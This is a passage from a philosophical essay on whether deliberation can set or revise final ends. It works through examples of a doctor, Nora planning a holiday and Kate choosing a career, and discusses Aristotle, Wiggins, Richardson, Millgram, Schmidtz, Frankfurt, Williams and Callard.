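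This shows only what follows from the assumptions. Aristotle says there must be a non-instrumental end because otherwise the series would never stop, but Vranas points out that it could run in a circle. A woman might swim in order to sleep well, sleep well in order to work well, and work well in order to afford the pool. Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that she would get everything she wanted but nothing she wanted for its own sake. Vranas replies that she could also want some of these things for their own sakes. If she enjoys swimming, her desires are not empty, even though she still swims to sleep well.

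The claim that there is a universal end needs separate support. Aristotle offers some by arranging pursuits in a hierarchy. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves generalship, and politics directs them all. But *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* argues that he allows for several such branching hierarchies, each with its own highest good. If so, Aristotle's argument does not show that everything people do serves one end.

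The same gap affects what we can infer from the doctor. These two claims are different:

- Every deliberation takes some goal as given.
- There is one goal that every deliberation takes as given.

If *G(g, d)* means that deliberation *d* takes goal *g* as given, the first claim is ∀*d* ∃*g* *G(g, d)* and the second is ∃*g* ∀*d* *G(g, d)*. On Monday the doctor might take healing as given and choose a treatment. On Tuesday he might take his family's welfare as given and ask whether to go on practising medicine. On Wednesday he might take doing some useful work as given and ask whether he is sacrificing too much for his family. He takes a goal as given each time, but no single goal is given on all three days.

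Cammack rejects the suggestion that Aristotle's doctor deliberated about his end earlier, partly because Aristotle insists that deliberation must stop somewhere. But each of these deliberations does stop somewhere, and they need not all stop at the same point.

A more modest regress argument succeeds. If every deliberation needs a goal, a person's first deliberation must have started from a goal she had not adopted by deliberating. But that goal might have been to get a toy from a high shelf when she was a small child. It need not have lasted into adulthood, let alone be the basis of all her later goals.

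### Health or living well

Aristotle says in Book I that the end of medicine is health, and in Book III his doctor starts from healing. But Aristotle also thinks that human beings do everything for the sake of living well, so it may seem unclear which goal the doctor starts from.

Price (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing deliberation from choice. A deliberation can serve a limited goal, even one that conflicts with the agent's view of how to live, but the ultimate end of a choice, in Aristotle's sense, is always living well. This explains how a weak-willed man can carefully work out how to get something he thinks he should not have, yet act against his choice when he takes it. So the doctor's deliberation can start from health while his choice to treat the patient also serves his living well.

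Only the narrower goal, health, helps the doctor much in choosing a treatment. He can reason from health to warmth and from warmth to rubbing, but the goal of living well is compatible with rubbing the patient, going home or giving up medicine. Like Nora's wish to be happy, it is too general for anyone to predict from it what he will do next. Living well matters more when he has to decide whether to treat the patient at all, for example if a messenger calls him out on the evening of his daughter's birthday. He cannot settle that question by considering health alone, because he also cares about his daughter.

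### Whether wisdom needs a plan of life

If wise people choose with a view to living well, they might need a comprehensive picture of what living well involves. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (Hardie, 1965) describes a person who reflects on his desires and plans to achieve at least his most important objectives as fully as possible. Hardie thinks Aristotle sometimes seems to be groping for this idea of a comprehensive plan. On stronger versions of the view, practical wisdom consists largely in having the right picture and working out what it requires in each case.

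In *Practical Wisdom* (1991), a chapter of her book, Broadie argues against such "Grand End" interpretations. Elsewhere in the book, she describes abilities that could serve many of the purposes of a plan. She thinks that people have not fully understood a practical situation until they know what to do in it. They learn practical wisdom when someone explains why a choice was good or what they failed to take into account. A senior doctor might tell a junior one that she should not have given a patient his diagnosis in front of his son. The junior doctor learns something about treating people well, although neither of them has said what a good life is.

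Inglis (2014), in *Philosophical Virtue*, defends the grand end. On her reading, the rulers of a good city must start from a clear grasp of the human good to make laws that promote virtue, and their own virtue partly consists in having a correct and articulate conception of happiness. Aristotle also says in Book I that people who know the highest good are more likely to succeed, like archers with a target. This is good evidence about lawgivers, who must arrange education and public offices for a whole city, but weaker evidence about doctors, whose task is much narrower. Pericles, Aristotle's own example of practical wisdom, fits either view. Aristotle credits him with seeing what is good for himself and for people in general, but he was a statesman and may not have had a worked-out theory of it.

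Knowing that living well includes health, friendship and honour is not enough for the doctor to decide whether to leave the birthday party. To decide by appeal to the grand end, he would need a picture of living well detailed enough to rank family evenings against patients with different degrees of fever, and hardly anybody has one. A defender of the grand end can answer that even a rough picture helps, by reminding him that he has missed the last three birthdays and that his daughter will not be a child for long.

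Broadie herself says that choosing with the supreme good in view is rational choice "par excellence". So she allows that a wise person can have living well in view, and presumably objects to the idea that he needs a full picture of it beforehand. This seems right for the doctor, who may not know how much the party matters to him compared with a stranger's fever until the messenger arrives.

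## Planning a good holiday: making a vague goal specific

A doctor with a feverish patient has a fair idea of what health is before he starts thinking about treatment. Someone planning a holiday often starts with a vaguer goal. Suppose Nora has two free weeks in June and wants an interesting holiday. She can't yet work out how to have one, because she doesn't know whether it would involve mountains, museums or a language course.

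Wiggins gives an interesting holiday, a satisfying profession and an amusing evening as examples of goals that people know only under a very vague description. He thinks the main problem in such cases is to find something the person could do that would count as what she wants, and he calls this a search for the best specification. If the first specification she finds is too difficult to carry out, she may have to look for a better one.

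Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives a more expensive example. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent around half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would enter a destination and read the newspaper until the vehicle got there, with no stops or changes. A commuter stuck in traffic might well say that somebody should build it. Millgram responds "build what?", because the description is too vague for anyone to ask suppliers to bid on a part. Someone first has to finish deciding what they want built.

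### What a perfect guidebook would leave out

Even if a guidebook correctly predicted what would happen on every holiday Nora could take, she would still have to judge which ones were interesting. It might predict that if she walks across the Pyrenees, it will rain on four days, she will get blisters, and she will share a hut with a retired beekeeper who talks until midnight. She could use the predictions to rule out trips she could not afford or finish, but they would not settle which of the others to take.

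If the guidebook could also predict how interested she would be, hour by hour, she could rule out any holiday that would bore her from start to finish. She would still have to decide how much each kind of interest counts. The beekeeper might absorb her for an evening, while a language course might be dull at the time but give her something to think about all winter. She would also have to decide whether she wants as much interest as possible or just enough of it, along with some sleep.

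Wiggins thinks people usually ask what to do in response to a particular situation, without trying to maximise anything. The situation may affect many things they care about, and they may not notice all of them at once. He calls the ability to notice them "situational appreciation". People exercise it partly by imagining what might happen and seeing which of their concerns it affects. Wiggins connects this ability with what Aristotle calls perception.

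In Wiggins's account, some feature of the situation strikes the person as important, and this brings to mind the general concern that makes it important. Nora is comparing mountain huts when she remembers that her sister Ida, who is recovering from a knee operation, has the same two weeks free. This reminds her how little she has seen of Ida in the last three years. Seeing Ida wasn't on her list of requirements for the holiday, though she would have agreed straight away that it mattered to her. For Wiggins, a person with practical wisdom considers as many relevant concerns as the importance of the decision warrants, so planning two weeks in June calls for considering fewer than deciding whether to marry.

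McDowell describes a similar ability in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He says that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires. This sensitivity amounts to knowledge, and we can think of it as a sort of perception. She doesn't need the concept of kindness, because it is enough that she sees an action as the thing to do. In the same way, Nora can see that Ida matters to her plans without a theory of good holidays.

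However, Nora may notice two things that matter and find that they conflict, like the doctor who cannot be both honest and kind. Wiggins doubts that there could be a rule for such cases.

### Kolnai on what deliberation is about

Aurel Kolnai went further than Wiggins in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), whose title contradicts Aristotle's remark about the doctor. He argued that finding the means to a single fixed goal is a technical question. If all Nora wants is to reach Palermo, she can check the timetable to see whether the night train from Rome will get her there. If both the train and a flight would get her there and she still hesitates, she must care about something besides arriving. Perhaps the flight is cheaper, but she would like to wake up beside the sea. Her choice of transport is then a choice between two goals, saving money and having a pleasant journey. For Kolnai, real deliberation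 consists in weighing goals against one another.

Few philosophers think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. A note in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes this view to Kolnai and Bernard Williams. It also lists several others, including Audi, Broome and Dancy, who accept non-instrumental reasoning but still treat instrumental reasoning as a central case. They have a point, because Nora could want to reach Palermo, know that the night train is the only way to get there, and still not form an intention to take it. If she does form that intention, she takes a step that the travel agent cannot take for her, and the step seems to be practical even though she is not weighing one goal against another.

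Kolnai's idea that finding means is purely technical is also open to question. O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, argues that an agent's reasons for pursuing an end help to determine what counts as a means to it. For example, a bus to a mountain hut is a means for someone who wants a bed there, but not for someone who wants the satisfaction of arriving on foot. Kolnai could reply that the second person's goal was to walk to the hut all along, and that finding means is technical again once the goal is properly described. This seems right, but finding means then depends on an accurate description of the goal, which Nora lacks.

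### Richardson's definition

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to deducing actions from rules and to reasoning from ends to means. He defines it as a relation between two ends or two norms. In a 1990 paper about moral norms, he gave four conditions for one norm to specify another. Applied to ends, they are roughly as follows:

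1. **Same type.** The two must be the same kind of thing. One end can specify another, but a permission cannot specify an end.
2. **Inclusion.** Every possible way of meeting the new end, taken strictly, must also be a way of meeting the original end, taken strictly.
3. **Added substance.** The new end must add something about what, where, when, why, how or with whom. Changing "all" to "some" is not enough.
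4. **Relevance.** None of the additions may be irrelevant to the original end.

The words "taken strictly" are there because Richardson thinks the ends and norms people start with can have exceptions. To check the second condition, we imagine versions of both ends without exceptions.

Suppose Nora considers travelling around Sicily with Ida on local trains. Like having an interesting holiday, this is an end. It adds a place, a companion and a way of travelling, each of which could affect how interesting the holiday is. Adding that she will wear green socks would fail the fourth condition, because the socks would not make the holiday more or less interesting.

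The second condition is harder to meet. Nora could spend two weeks travelling around Sicily on local trains, have food poisoning the whole time, and not have an interesting holiday. To meet the condition, the new end has to keep the original description, as in "have an interesting holiday by travelling around Sicily on local trains". The condition then ensures that Nora has not replaced her original goal with a different one, but she still has to judge what would be interesting.

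The definition also doesn't distinguish good specifications from bad ones. For example, an interesting holiday touring the car parks of Belgium would meet all four conditions. Richardson had already proposed a standard in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*: a person should specify an end in the way that produces the best fit among all her ends. He gives something like Wiggins's situational appreciation a role, because her trained perception of the situation helps her notice which ends are relevant.

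### Two rounds of planning

Nora's first idea is to spend the two weeks walking across the Pyrenees from hut to hut. The plan is specific enough for her to look up prices and train times. Then she remembers that her sister Ida cannot walk in the mountains this year, so the plan conflicts with her goal of spending time with Ida.

She could keep the walk and see Ida for a long weekend in September. But when she asks herself what attracted her to the walk, she realises it was finding her own way through an unfamiliar place, more than the height or the exercise. Ida could enjoy that too if they travelled mostly by train. Nora gives up the walk and decides on Sicily, with nothing booked after the first night.

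Sicily costs more than the huts, which creates a second conflict. Nora is putting aside £300 a month to save £3,600 this year towards a flat. If she pays for the trip, she can't save anything in May or June. This time she keeps the holiday and changes her savings plan. She will put aside £400 a month from July to December to make up the missing £600.

By Richardson's definition, neither new plan is a specification of the plan it replaces. Taking trains around Sicily is not a way of walking across the Pyrenees, and saving nothing in June is not a way of saving £300 every month. In each case, Nora went back to a more general goal and specified it again. The definition explains how each plan relates to the general goal, but the standard of fit is needed to explain why she replaced the first plan with the second.

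Nora clearly had some goals before she began deliberating, including an interesting holiday, time with Ida and a flat. The goal of travelling around Sicily came out of her deliberation. She also learned something about what she finds interesting that she could not have told a travel agent at the start.

### Whether the specification is arbitrary

One objection is that nothing makes Sicily a better specification than many others. Richardson answers that Sicily fits Nora's other goals better. This is a good answer when the alternative is the Pyrenees, since Nora can point to Ida's knee. But it leaves open what good fit is and how anyone could tell that one plan fits better than another.

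Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, raises problems for a closely related method, which Nelson Goodman proposed for rules of inference and John Rawls for principles of justice. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree, and in the "wide" version they also take account of everything else they accept. Millgram thinks philosophers are mistaken when they treat the result as coherent, as they often do. He compares the process to a political party changing one part of its platform to keep one faction and another part to keep a second. The platform may end up in equilibrium, but nobody should expect it to be coherent. Nora could plan a holiday the same way and include something for every wish, with two days of hills, a morning of pottery and an afternoon on the beach. The plan would contain no conflicts, but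 it might not make a good holiday.

In the 1990s, Millgram and Paul Thagard developed a theory of deliberation based on coherence. In a formal version that Thagard published with Karsten Verbeurgt in 1998, a person divides a set of elements into those she accepts and those she rejects. Pairs of elements that support each other or conflict form constraints. She satisfies a constraint between supporting elements by accepting both or rejecting both, and one between conflicting elements by accepting only one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one that satisfies constraints with the highest total weight.

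We can try this on Nora's first conflict, using invented weights and three elements: the walk, the trains and time with Ida.

| Constraint | Weight | Accept trains and Ida | Accept only the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walk and the trains exclude each other | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The trains and time with Ida support each other | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The walk and time with Ida conflict | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time with Ida matters in itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |
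| The walk appeals in itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 |

The walk scores 3 on the second line because Nora would be rejecting both the trains and time with Ida. The trains win by one point, but if the walk's own appeal had a weight of 3, the walk would win 14 to 13. So the result depends on the weights, and Nora has no obvious way to find out what they are.

The best division is also hard to find when there are many elements. Three elements give only 2³ = 8 divisions, but twenty give more than a million, and nobody knows a quick method guaranteed to find the best one in every large case. Millgram points out that people who use reflective equilibrium may similarly have to settle for less than the best result, and that this matters more in some fields than in others. It could matter a lot to Nora, because the second-best division in the table would give her a completely different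 holiday, without her sister.

Richardson had rejected the demand for a formal method well before Millgram's paper on specificationism. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, quotes Richardson's remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". Richardson also denies that such reasoning has to stop at any one point, and says that the deliberator "declares closure". This is a reasonable reply to the demand for an algorithm, since people can tell a good translation from a bad one without calculating anything. But if Nora both judges the fit and decides when to stop, it is hard to say what would show that she had stopped too early.

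Millgram also argues that we should assume reflective equilibrium works only in a narrow range of cases, where there is some particular reason to trust the judgements. He thinks linguistics is clearly one of these. Researchers adjust rules of grammar to fit native speakers' judgements, and sometimes overrule a speaker. Speakers have to share a language to communicate, so they cannot all be badly wrong about its grammar.

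Holidays may be closer to grammar than to medicine, because Nora is unlikely to be wrong about almost everything that interests her, as she could be about what would cure her headache. She can therefore test a holiday plan fairly well by checking whether it fits her own judgements and goals. This test is less reliable on matters where she has little experience, such as how she and Ida would get on after ten days in small hotel rooms. Her choice of Sicily over Sardinia may be arbitrary, which does no harm if both would fit equally well.

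### Whether fit only serves existing goals

An instrumentalist can accept nearly everything in this story, since instrumentalism allows people to revise one goal for the sake of the others. Fehige gives the examples of trying to lose a taste for cigarettes or an unrequited love. He says he knows of no rational guide to changing one's desires except the promise of satisfying more of them. On this view, there is no reason to prefer collecting stamps to collecting coins, and presumably none to prefer trains to mountains, except through the other things a person wants. If so, the input to Nora's deliberation was her whole set of goals, and she only worked out how to satisfy more of them.

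Richardson denies that rational deliberation has to treat some ends as fixed criteria. He criticises the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that rational choice requires a common measure of value. In the passage Garver quotes, Richardson says that Sidgwick confuses how general a judgement is with how much authority it has. Richardson thinks that some of the judgements people hold most firmly are quite concrete. For instance, Nora may be surer that she wants to spend this June with Ida than that holidays are for getting away from family, and the concrete judgement can then lead her to revise the general one.

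This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a particular goal must stay fixed. It is less effective against Fehige, who can agree that any single desire may change and still say that the reason for changing it comes from the person's other desires. Millgram reports a similar complaint that reflective equilibrium seems to preserve most of what people already think, however they came to think it. Two people who begin with different goals could each reach an excellent fit and plan very different lives.

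Fit can also be too easy to achieve. Nora could remove every conflict by deciding that all she wants is two weeks on the sofa. Fehige has some sympathy with this approach and quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who advised people to want things to happen as they do happen. Fehige adds that constantly changing one's desires would rarely be worthwhile, because it hurts and because each new project needs its own skills and friends. Richardson could say that Nora holds some of her goals too firmly to drop them for a better fit. But how firmly she holds them is partly settled before she deliberates, so her deliberation still depends on her existing goals.

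The objection therefore seems to succeed against fit alone, but it is weaker if experience and other people's views can also change a person's goals. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* suggests treating equilibrium as a sign that one should try out views one does not share, perhaps tentatively. If Nora's holidays have fitted all her other goals perfectly for ten years, she might let Ida choose the next one. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* recommends attending to pleasure, which could also change her goals. Nora might come back from the holiday Ida chose with a liking for opera that none of her earlier goals required. This does not settle whether reasoning can lead her to a wholly new final goal.

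### Whether the specified goal is new

Richardson expects some readers to call his conclusion a "purely verbal victory". They may grant that we can talk of deliberating about ends without contradiction, but deny that deliberation can change ends rationally. A related complaint is that Nora wanted an interesting holiday and a trip to Sicily is one, so calling the trip a new goal adds nothing.

Fehige makes a version of this complaint about one of Richardson's examples. A politician plans to help homeless people in order to impress voters. As he thinks about their condition, he sees how appalling it is and comes to want to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end, while Fehige says that he has discovered what his ends were. They agree that it is now rational for him to help.

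Fehige argues that someone who would stop wanting a thing if he looked at it more closely never really wanted it. He applies this to an example of McDowell's, in which a person seems to want to tell the truth, realises that this would betray a friend's secret, and no longer seems to want to. McDowell says the discovery "silenced" the desire, while Fehige says the person never wanted to tell the truth in a way that betrayed a friend. He could likewise say Nora never wanted to cross the Pyrenees in a way that was bad for Ida.

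This is plausible about the Pyrenees, but less so about Sicily. Fehige's test for a desire requires the person to imagine its object fully, and nobody, including Nora, can fully imagine an interesting holiday in general, only particular ones. If Sicily, Sardinia and the Scottish islands would all please her equally, she cannot discover the answer by consulting her feelings, and she has to choose. Fehige can say that she is picking one way of satisfying a wider desire, but then she is no longer just finding out what she wanted.

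Part of the disagreement is about what an end is. *Ends in deliberation* (Richardson, 1994) describes an end as something central to deliberation about what to do, either because it frames the deliberator's problems or because it is itself open to deliberation. By Fehige's test, Nora may have had the goal of seeing Sicily for years without knowing it, but in Richardson's sense she acquired it when she began to plan around it.

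The second way of speaking reflects a real difference in what she does. A Sicilian rail strike would not have mattered to her in March, but in June it is a problem, and she starts looking up buses from Palermo to Agrigento. Her wish for an interesting holiday does not explain this by itself, because she could also satisfy it by going to Wales.

The goal of travelling around Sicily still depends on the one she started with. If she became convinced that the trip would bore both her and Ida, she would probably cancel it. Richardson's politician, by contrast, would go on wanting to help homeless people even if he lost the election.

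## Choosing a career: whether reasoning can produce a new final goal

A career can outlast the wish that led someone to take it up, whereas Nora would probably cancel her trip to Sicily if she stopped expecting it to be interesting. Schmidtz imagines Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school, and in time she pursues surgery as an end in itself. If she reached this final goal by reasoning, then reasoning can produce a new final goal.

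Schmidtz calls Kate's wish to settle on a career a maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery), an end that someone achieves by coming to have other ends. Schmidtz first published the account in 1994 and presents it as an answer to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about means. If choosing a final end can be a means to a maieutic end, then people deliberating about how to achieve a maieutic end are also deliberating about final ends. The argument uses only means-end reasoning, which instrumentalists already accept.

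### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing a goal can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. So even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery need not be only a means for her. He uses his own love of writing as an example. It may have helped him get a university job, and he may have known that it would when he began to cultivate it, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

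Kate's case also differs from Nora's specification of her holiday. Throughout the two weeks, taking trains around Sicily is Nora's way of having an interesting holiday. But operating on patients is not Kate's way of settling on a career, because she met that teenage goal when she enrolled. The goal will return only if she gives up surgery and wants something new. If she had become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to carry on.

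A critic could answer that Kate still wants to have a career and acts for the sake of having one. Schmidtz says something can matter to a person without being a goal she is pursuing. His car matters to him while it is safely parked, but he has to chase it only if the brake fails on a hill.

This works less well for the broader goal of finding something to live for, which Schmidtz thinks lies behind the wish for a career. Kate can have a career and still want more to live for. In Schmidtz's marriage example, she wants to find a husband and finds one, but he dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she could start looking again. She can't, because her devotion was to him in particular.

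These examples make it plausible that a goal can become independent of the one it originally served. It is less clear how much of this is due to reasoning. Kate stopped deliberating when she decided to become a surgeon, and at that point she may have wanted this mainly to have a career. Her devotion came later, from doing the work. Schmidtz accepts that people often acquire final ends by habituation, and that they gradually grow to love someone. But a person can sometimes foresee the change and choose with it in mind. A student who feels ambivalent about every subject can choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

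### Why it helps to have final goals

Kate might ask why she should want a new final goal at all. Harry Frankfurt (2009) argues in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, an essay from 1992, that having one is useful. He starts from the familiar idea that a means gets its value from an end outside itself, then argues that final ends are also valuable for the activity they make possible. In his view, people need something worthwhile to do, and without final goals their activity would have no purpose.

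On this view, the best goal is not always the one with the best result. In an example Schmidtz takes from the essay, someone could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. So Kate has to consider how she would spend her days as a surgeon as well as how many people she would cure.

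Frankfurt returned to the subject in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), where he says that activity without final ends would have no real point. Everything a person did would be preparation for something else, and she would tend to lose interest in it. In *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* (2007), Moran points out that people never finish being parents or musicians, yet these activities need not seem empty. He also doubts that anyone could have only instrumental goals. A man who says he works only to pay the rent will soon have to mention something he values for itself, like the man Hume questions about exercise.

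If nobody can lack final goals altogether, the danger of lacking them does not give Kate a reason to find one. She presumably already has several, such as playing tennis or seeing her friends. Moran thinks Frankfurt must mean goals that organise a whole life, and he is not convinced that a good life needs any. A weaker version of Frankfurt's argument still gives Kate a good reason to want a vocation, even if plenty of people live well without one. Tennis and friends leave most of her week empty, and a vocation would give her years of things to learn and do.

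### Whether the input has only moved up a level

Someone who thinks that goals are inputs can accept all of this, because Kate started with the goal of having something to live for and reasoned about how to achieve it. That goal explains why she took up some career, but it seems too general to explain which one she chose, since she could have achieved it equally well by taking up law.

Schmidtz concedes that deliberation has to start somewhere. He quotes Frankfurt's claim that nobody can ask what his final ends should be unless he already cares about some things. But he compares these starting points to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations of a building. His main example is survival. People have this goal without choosing it, but it may weaken if they have nothing to live for, which gives them a reason to acquire other goals. They then want to stay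 alive partly to pursue those goals. Kate might at first want a career because it would give her something to get up for, and later look after her health because she has patients to treat.

In the finished arrangement, every goal has a rationale. Schmidtz admits that the chain is circular, but he does not think the circle is vicious, because each link is a factual claim about what helps with what. He also thinks that justifying every link justifies the whole chain. This second claim is harder to accept, because a lawyer could have a chain just as complete as Kate's. Neither chain would show that surgery was better to live for than law, or that either was worth living for.

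The launching pad analogy is a better reply to the claim that the first goal controls everything that follows. Moran makes a similar point about Frankfurt. All inquiry starts from some beliefs, but this does not make it circular, because the inquirer can revise those beliefs later. In the same way, Kate's early goals can help her choose a career without remaining the reason she pursues it.

On the choice between medicine and law, Schmidtz agrees that either would satisfy the wish to settle on a career. He therefore looks to the broader goal, which people can achieve to a greater or lesser degree, and suggests some things to consider:

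- **Importance.** Kate should ask whether she would feel that the work mattered. This does not mean choosing the most important work there is. Somebody might get more to live for from coaching a children's football team than from trying to end world hunger, which could leave him overwhelmed.
- **Competence.** People want to be good at what they do. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the satisfaction that surgery could.
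- **Difficulty.** People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble.
- **Effects on the person.** A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied with chess because he has lost the capacity to care about anything else. He may have less to live for than he could have had.

These considerations might favour medicine if Kate has steady hands and hates paperwork. But they do so by adding her talents and her wish to be competent to the inputs. Schmidtz also expects that they will sometimes leave the choice open. He thinks she should then pick something and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually has to buy one even if no model is clearly the best.

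If Kate picks medicine in this way, no earlier goal explains why she chose it over law, but her new goal explains a lot of what she does next, such as taking chemistry and turning down a job in a law office. This seems to be the best reply to the objection that her deliberation still had a goal as its input, only a higher-level one. Kate wanted something to live for from the start, but someone who knew only that could not have predicted the goal that now guides her life.

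A more serious limit of the account is that a reason to acquire a goal need not be a reason in favour of what the goal is about. Suppose a hypnotist could make Kate love counting paving stones. If this kept her busy and gave her plenty to live for, she might have a reason to see him, but she would not have learned anything good about paving stones. Schmidtz could reply that counting them would not use her talents and that nobody would depend on her for it. He also acknowledges that he is defending final ends as rational choices, not as rational in themselves. But people who choose a vocation usually hope to find something that deserves their devotion.

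### Petrol and gin

Schmidtz explains how a person could have a reason to take on a new goal. A further question is which goals she could have a reason to take on, given what she cares about now. The best-known answer comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He calls whatever can motivate a person her "subjective motivational set", or *S*. It includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things. Roughly, he thinks that she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from *S* to being motivated to do it.

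Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, but Williams says that he has no reason to drink it and only thinks he does. We can describe his mistake in two ways. He may want to drink what is in the bottle, in which case the desire itself depends on a false belief. Or he may want gin, in which case the desire is fine but he is wrong about how to satisfy it. Kate would be in a similar position if she wanted to be a surgeon only because she thought that surgeons worked short hours.

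Deliberation can do more than correct false beliefs. Williams says that people can find the most convenient or pleasant way of getting what they want, arrange to do two things at different times, decide which of two conflicting things matters more to them, or make a vague goal more specific. Imagining in detail what something would be like can also end a desire for it or create a new one. Kate might give up on surgery after imagining the night shifts, or begin to want it after hearing a surgeon describe a difficult operation. *S* can therefore gain and lose members while she deliberates.

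### Owen Wingrave's family

Williams tests his view against a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he must join the army for the sake of the family's honour. Owen hates everything about military life. The family might say that there is a reason for him to join, and might not withdraw the claim even if they knew that none of his motives could lead him to do so. Williams calls this an external reason, because it is supposed to apply to Owen whatever his motives are. An internal reason depends on his motives. The argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

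1. If something is a reason for Owen to join the army, it must be possible for him to join for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain why he joined.
2. The external reason cannot explain this by itself, because it is supposed to exist even while he has no motivation to join.
3. Owen's *belief* that family honour is a reason could explain it. But once he believes this, he has a motive to join, and so he also has an internal reason.
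4. The defender of external reasons therefore has to say how Owen could come to believe it by deliberating correctly, although he has no motive from which the deliberation could start.

Williams does not see how anyone could meet the last demand. The family might win Owen over with a moving speech, but that would not show that he had been irrational before. They could call him selfish or say that things would be better if he joined, and they might be right. But Williams thinks that accusing him of irrationality as well is "bluff".

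Christine Korsgaard argued in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that the link between reasons and motivation rules out less than it seems to. If certain principles can move every rational person, then everyone can reach the reasons those principles give, whatever else she wants. In "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), McDowell questioned the fourth step. A person might come to see a reason correctly through something like a conversion rather than deliberation, and the reason could have existed all along. This is a fair challenge to Williams's argument, but it does not support the view that *reasoning* could have brought Owen round.

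Williams also says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. He regards this vagueness as an advantage of his theory, because practical reasoning is imaginative and open-ended. But the more he counts as sound deliberation, the less his requirement excludes. If a speech that stirs Owen's imagination counts, his family may have been right that he has a reason to join the army.

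Maieutic ends make the requirement even easier to meet. Suppose Kate also comes from a family of surgeons, who tell her that she would grow to love the work. If they are right, she has an internal reason to try surgery, because she wants something to love. Even Owen would have some reason to join the army if he were desperate for a vocation and would come to love soldiering. His hatred of military life might outweigh that reason, but he could still reach it from his own motives.

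### The tree that Michelle revived

Williams allows experience and imagination to change what a person wants, but she must still be able to reach a reason by deliberating from the motives she already has. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks people can learn what matters much as they learn facts, through what he calls practical induction. In one of his examples, Michelle brings a tree back to life. Millgram says she learns from experience that doing this is pleasurable, and that the challenge makes it so.

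The second lesson gives her some reason to think that other challenges would be worth taking on, including ones unrelated to trees. She could be wrong, as with any induction. Perhaps she enjoyed being outdoors in spring. She could check by looking after a healthy tree that needs only watering, and then by trying something difficult indoors. If the healthy tree bores her and the indoor project doesn't, her explanation becomes more plausible.

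A summer job in a hospital could teach Kate something similar. She might take it only for the money, then find that she looks forward to the difficult cases. An instrumentalist will say that she always wanted pleasure and has just found a new way to get it. But Millgram does not equate pleasure with one particular sensation. Elation can come with light-headedness, butterflies in the stomach or no special sensation, and someone absorbed in a task may not notice that she is elated. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he treats pleasure as evidence that something is desirable, not as what people are really after.

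By Fehige's test, Kate may already have wanted difficult cases before the summer. But she could not imagine them vividly until she had seen some, so she needed the job to find out whether she wanted them, and no amount of reflection on her other goals would have replaced it.

Practical induction therefore seems able to produce new final goals, and it can give Kate a reason to choose medicine over law if she tries both. It also has an advantage over going to the hypnotist, because Kate learns about the work as well as about herself. Its weak point is the inference from enjoying something to its being valuable. People also enjoy gambling and spiteful gossip, so Kate sometimes needs other grounds for trusting her enjoyment.

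### Taking a class to learn to love music

A practice such as surgery may have rewards that only people trained in it can recognise, and one summer may not be enough training. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard discusses people who work at acquiring a value they do not yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. She cannot be listening to the symphony just for its beauty, because if she could already hear that, she would not need the class. She is not there only for the grade either, because she would think the class had failed if she got top marks and still found the music dull.

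Callard says that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she does not yet grasp properly. Part of this reason is something she can appreciate now, such as her admiration for her teacher, the appeal of being a musical person, or the chocolate she has promised herself at the end of the slow movement. The other part is the value of music itself, which she understands only vaguely. She knows that her present reasons are inadequate and hopes to replace them with better ones.

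At the beginning, Kate would be happy with any vocation that gave her enough to live for, whereas the music student is trying to appreciate one thing in particular. In medical school, Kate becomes more like the music student if she begins to sense what experienced surgeons care about and tries to care about it too. Callard distinguishes this from ambition, in which someone works hard for something she can already value fully, such as money or status.

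The music student would be dissatisfied if she learned only what to say at concerts. This is good evidence that she wants something other than to be cultured, contrary to what an instrumentalist may suspect. A defender of existing goals can say that she wanted to love music from the start, and that seems right. But she did not yet love it, and she could not have explained then what she would be listening for.

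Callard thinks the values the music student ends up with explain what she was trying to do all along. This makes it hard to tell when someone has made a mistake, because a recruit to a cult may also admire his teachers, sense something he does not yet understand, and later be grateful that he persevered. To distinguish the two, we have to say that music is worth loving and the cult's doctrine is not. The student cannot be sure of this in advance, so she has to rely partly on other people's judgement and partly on whether the music becomes more interesting as she learns to follow it.

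### When the choice changes the chooser

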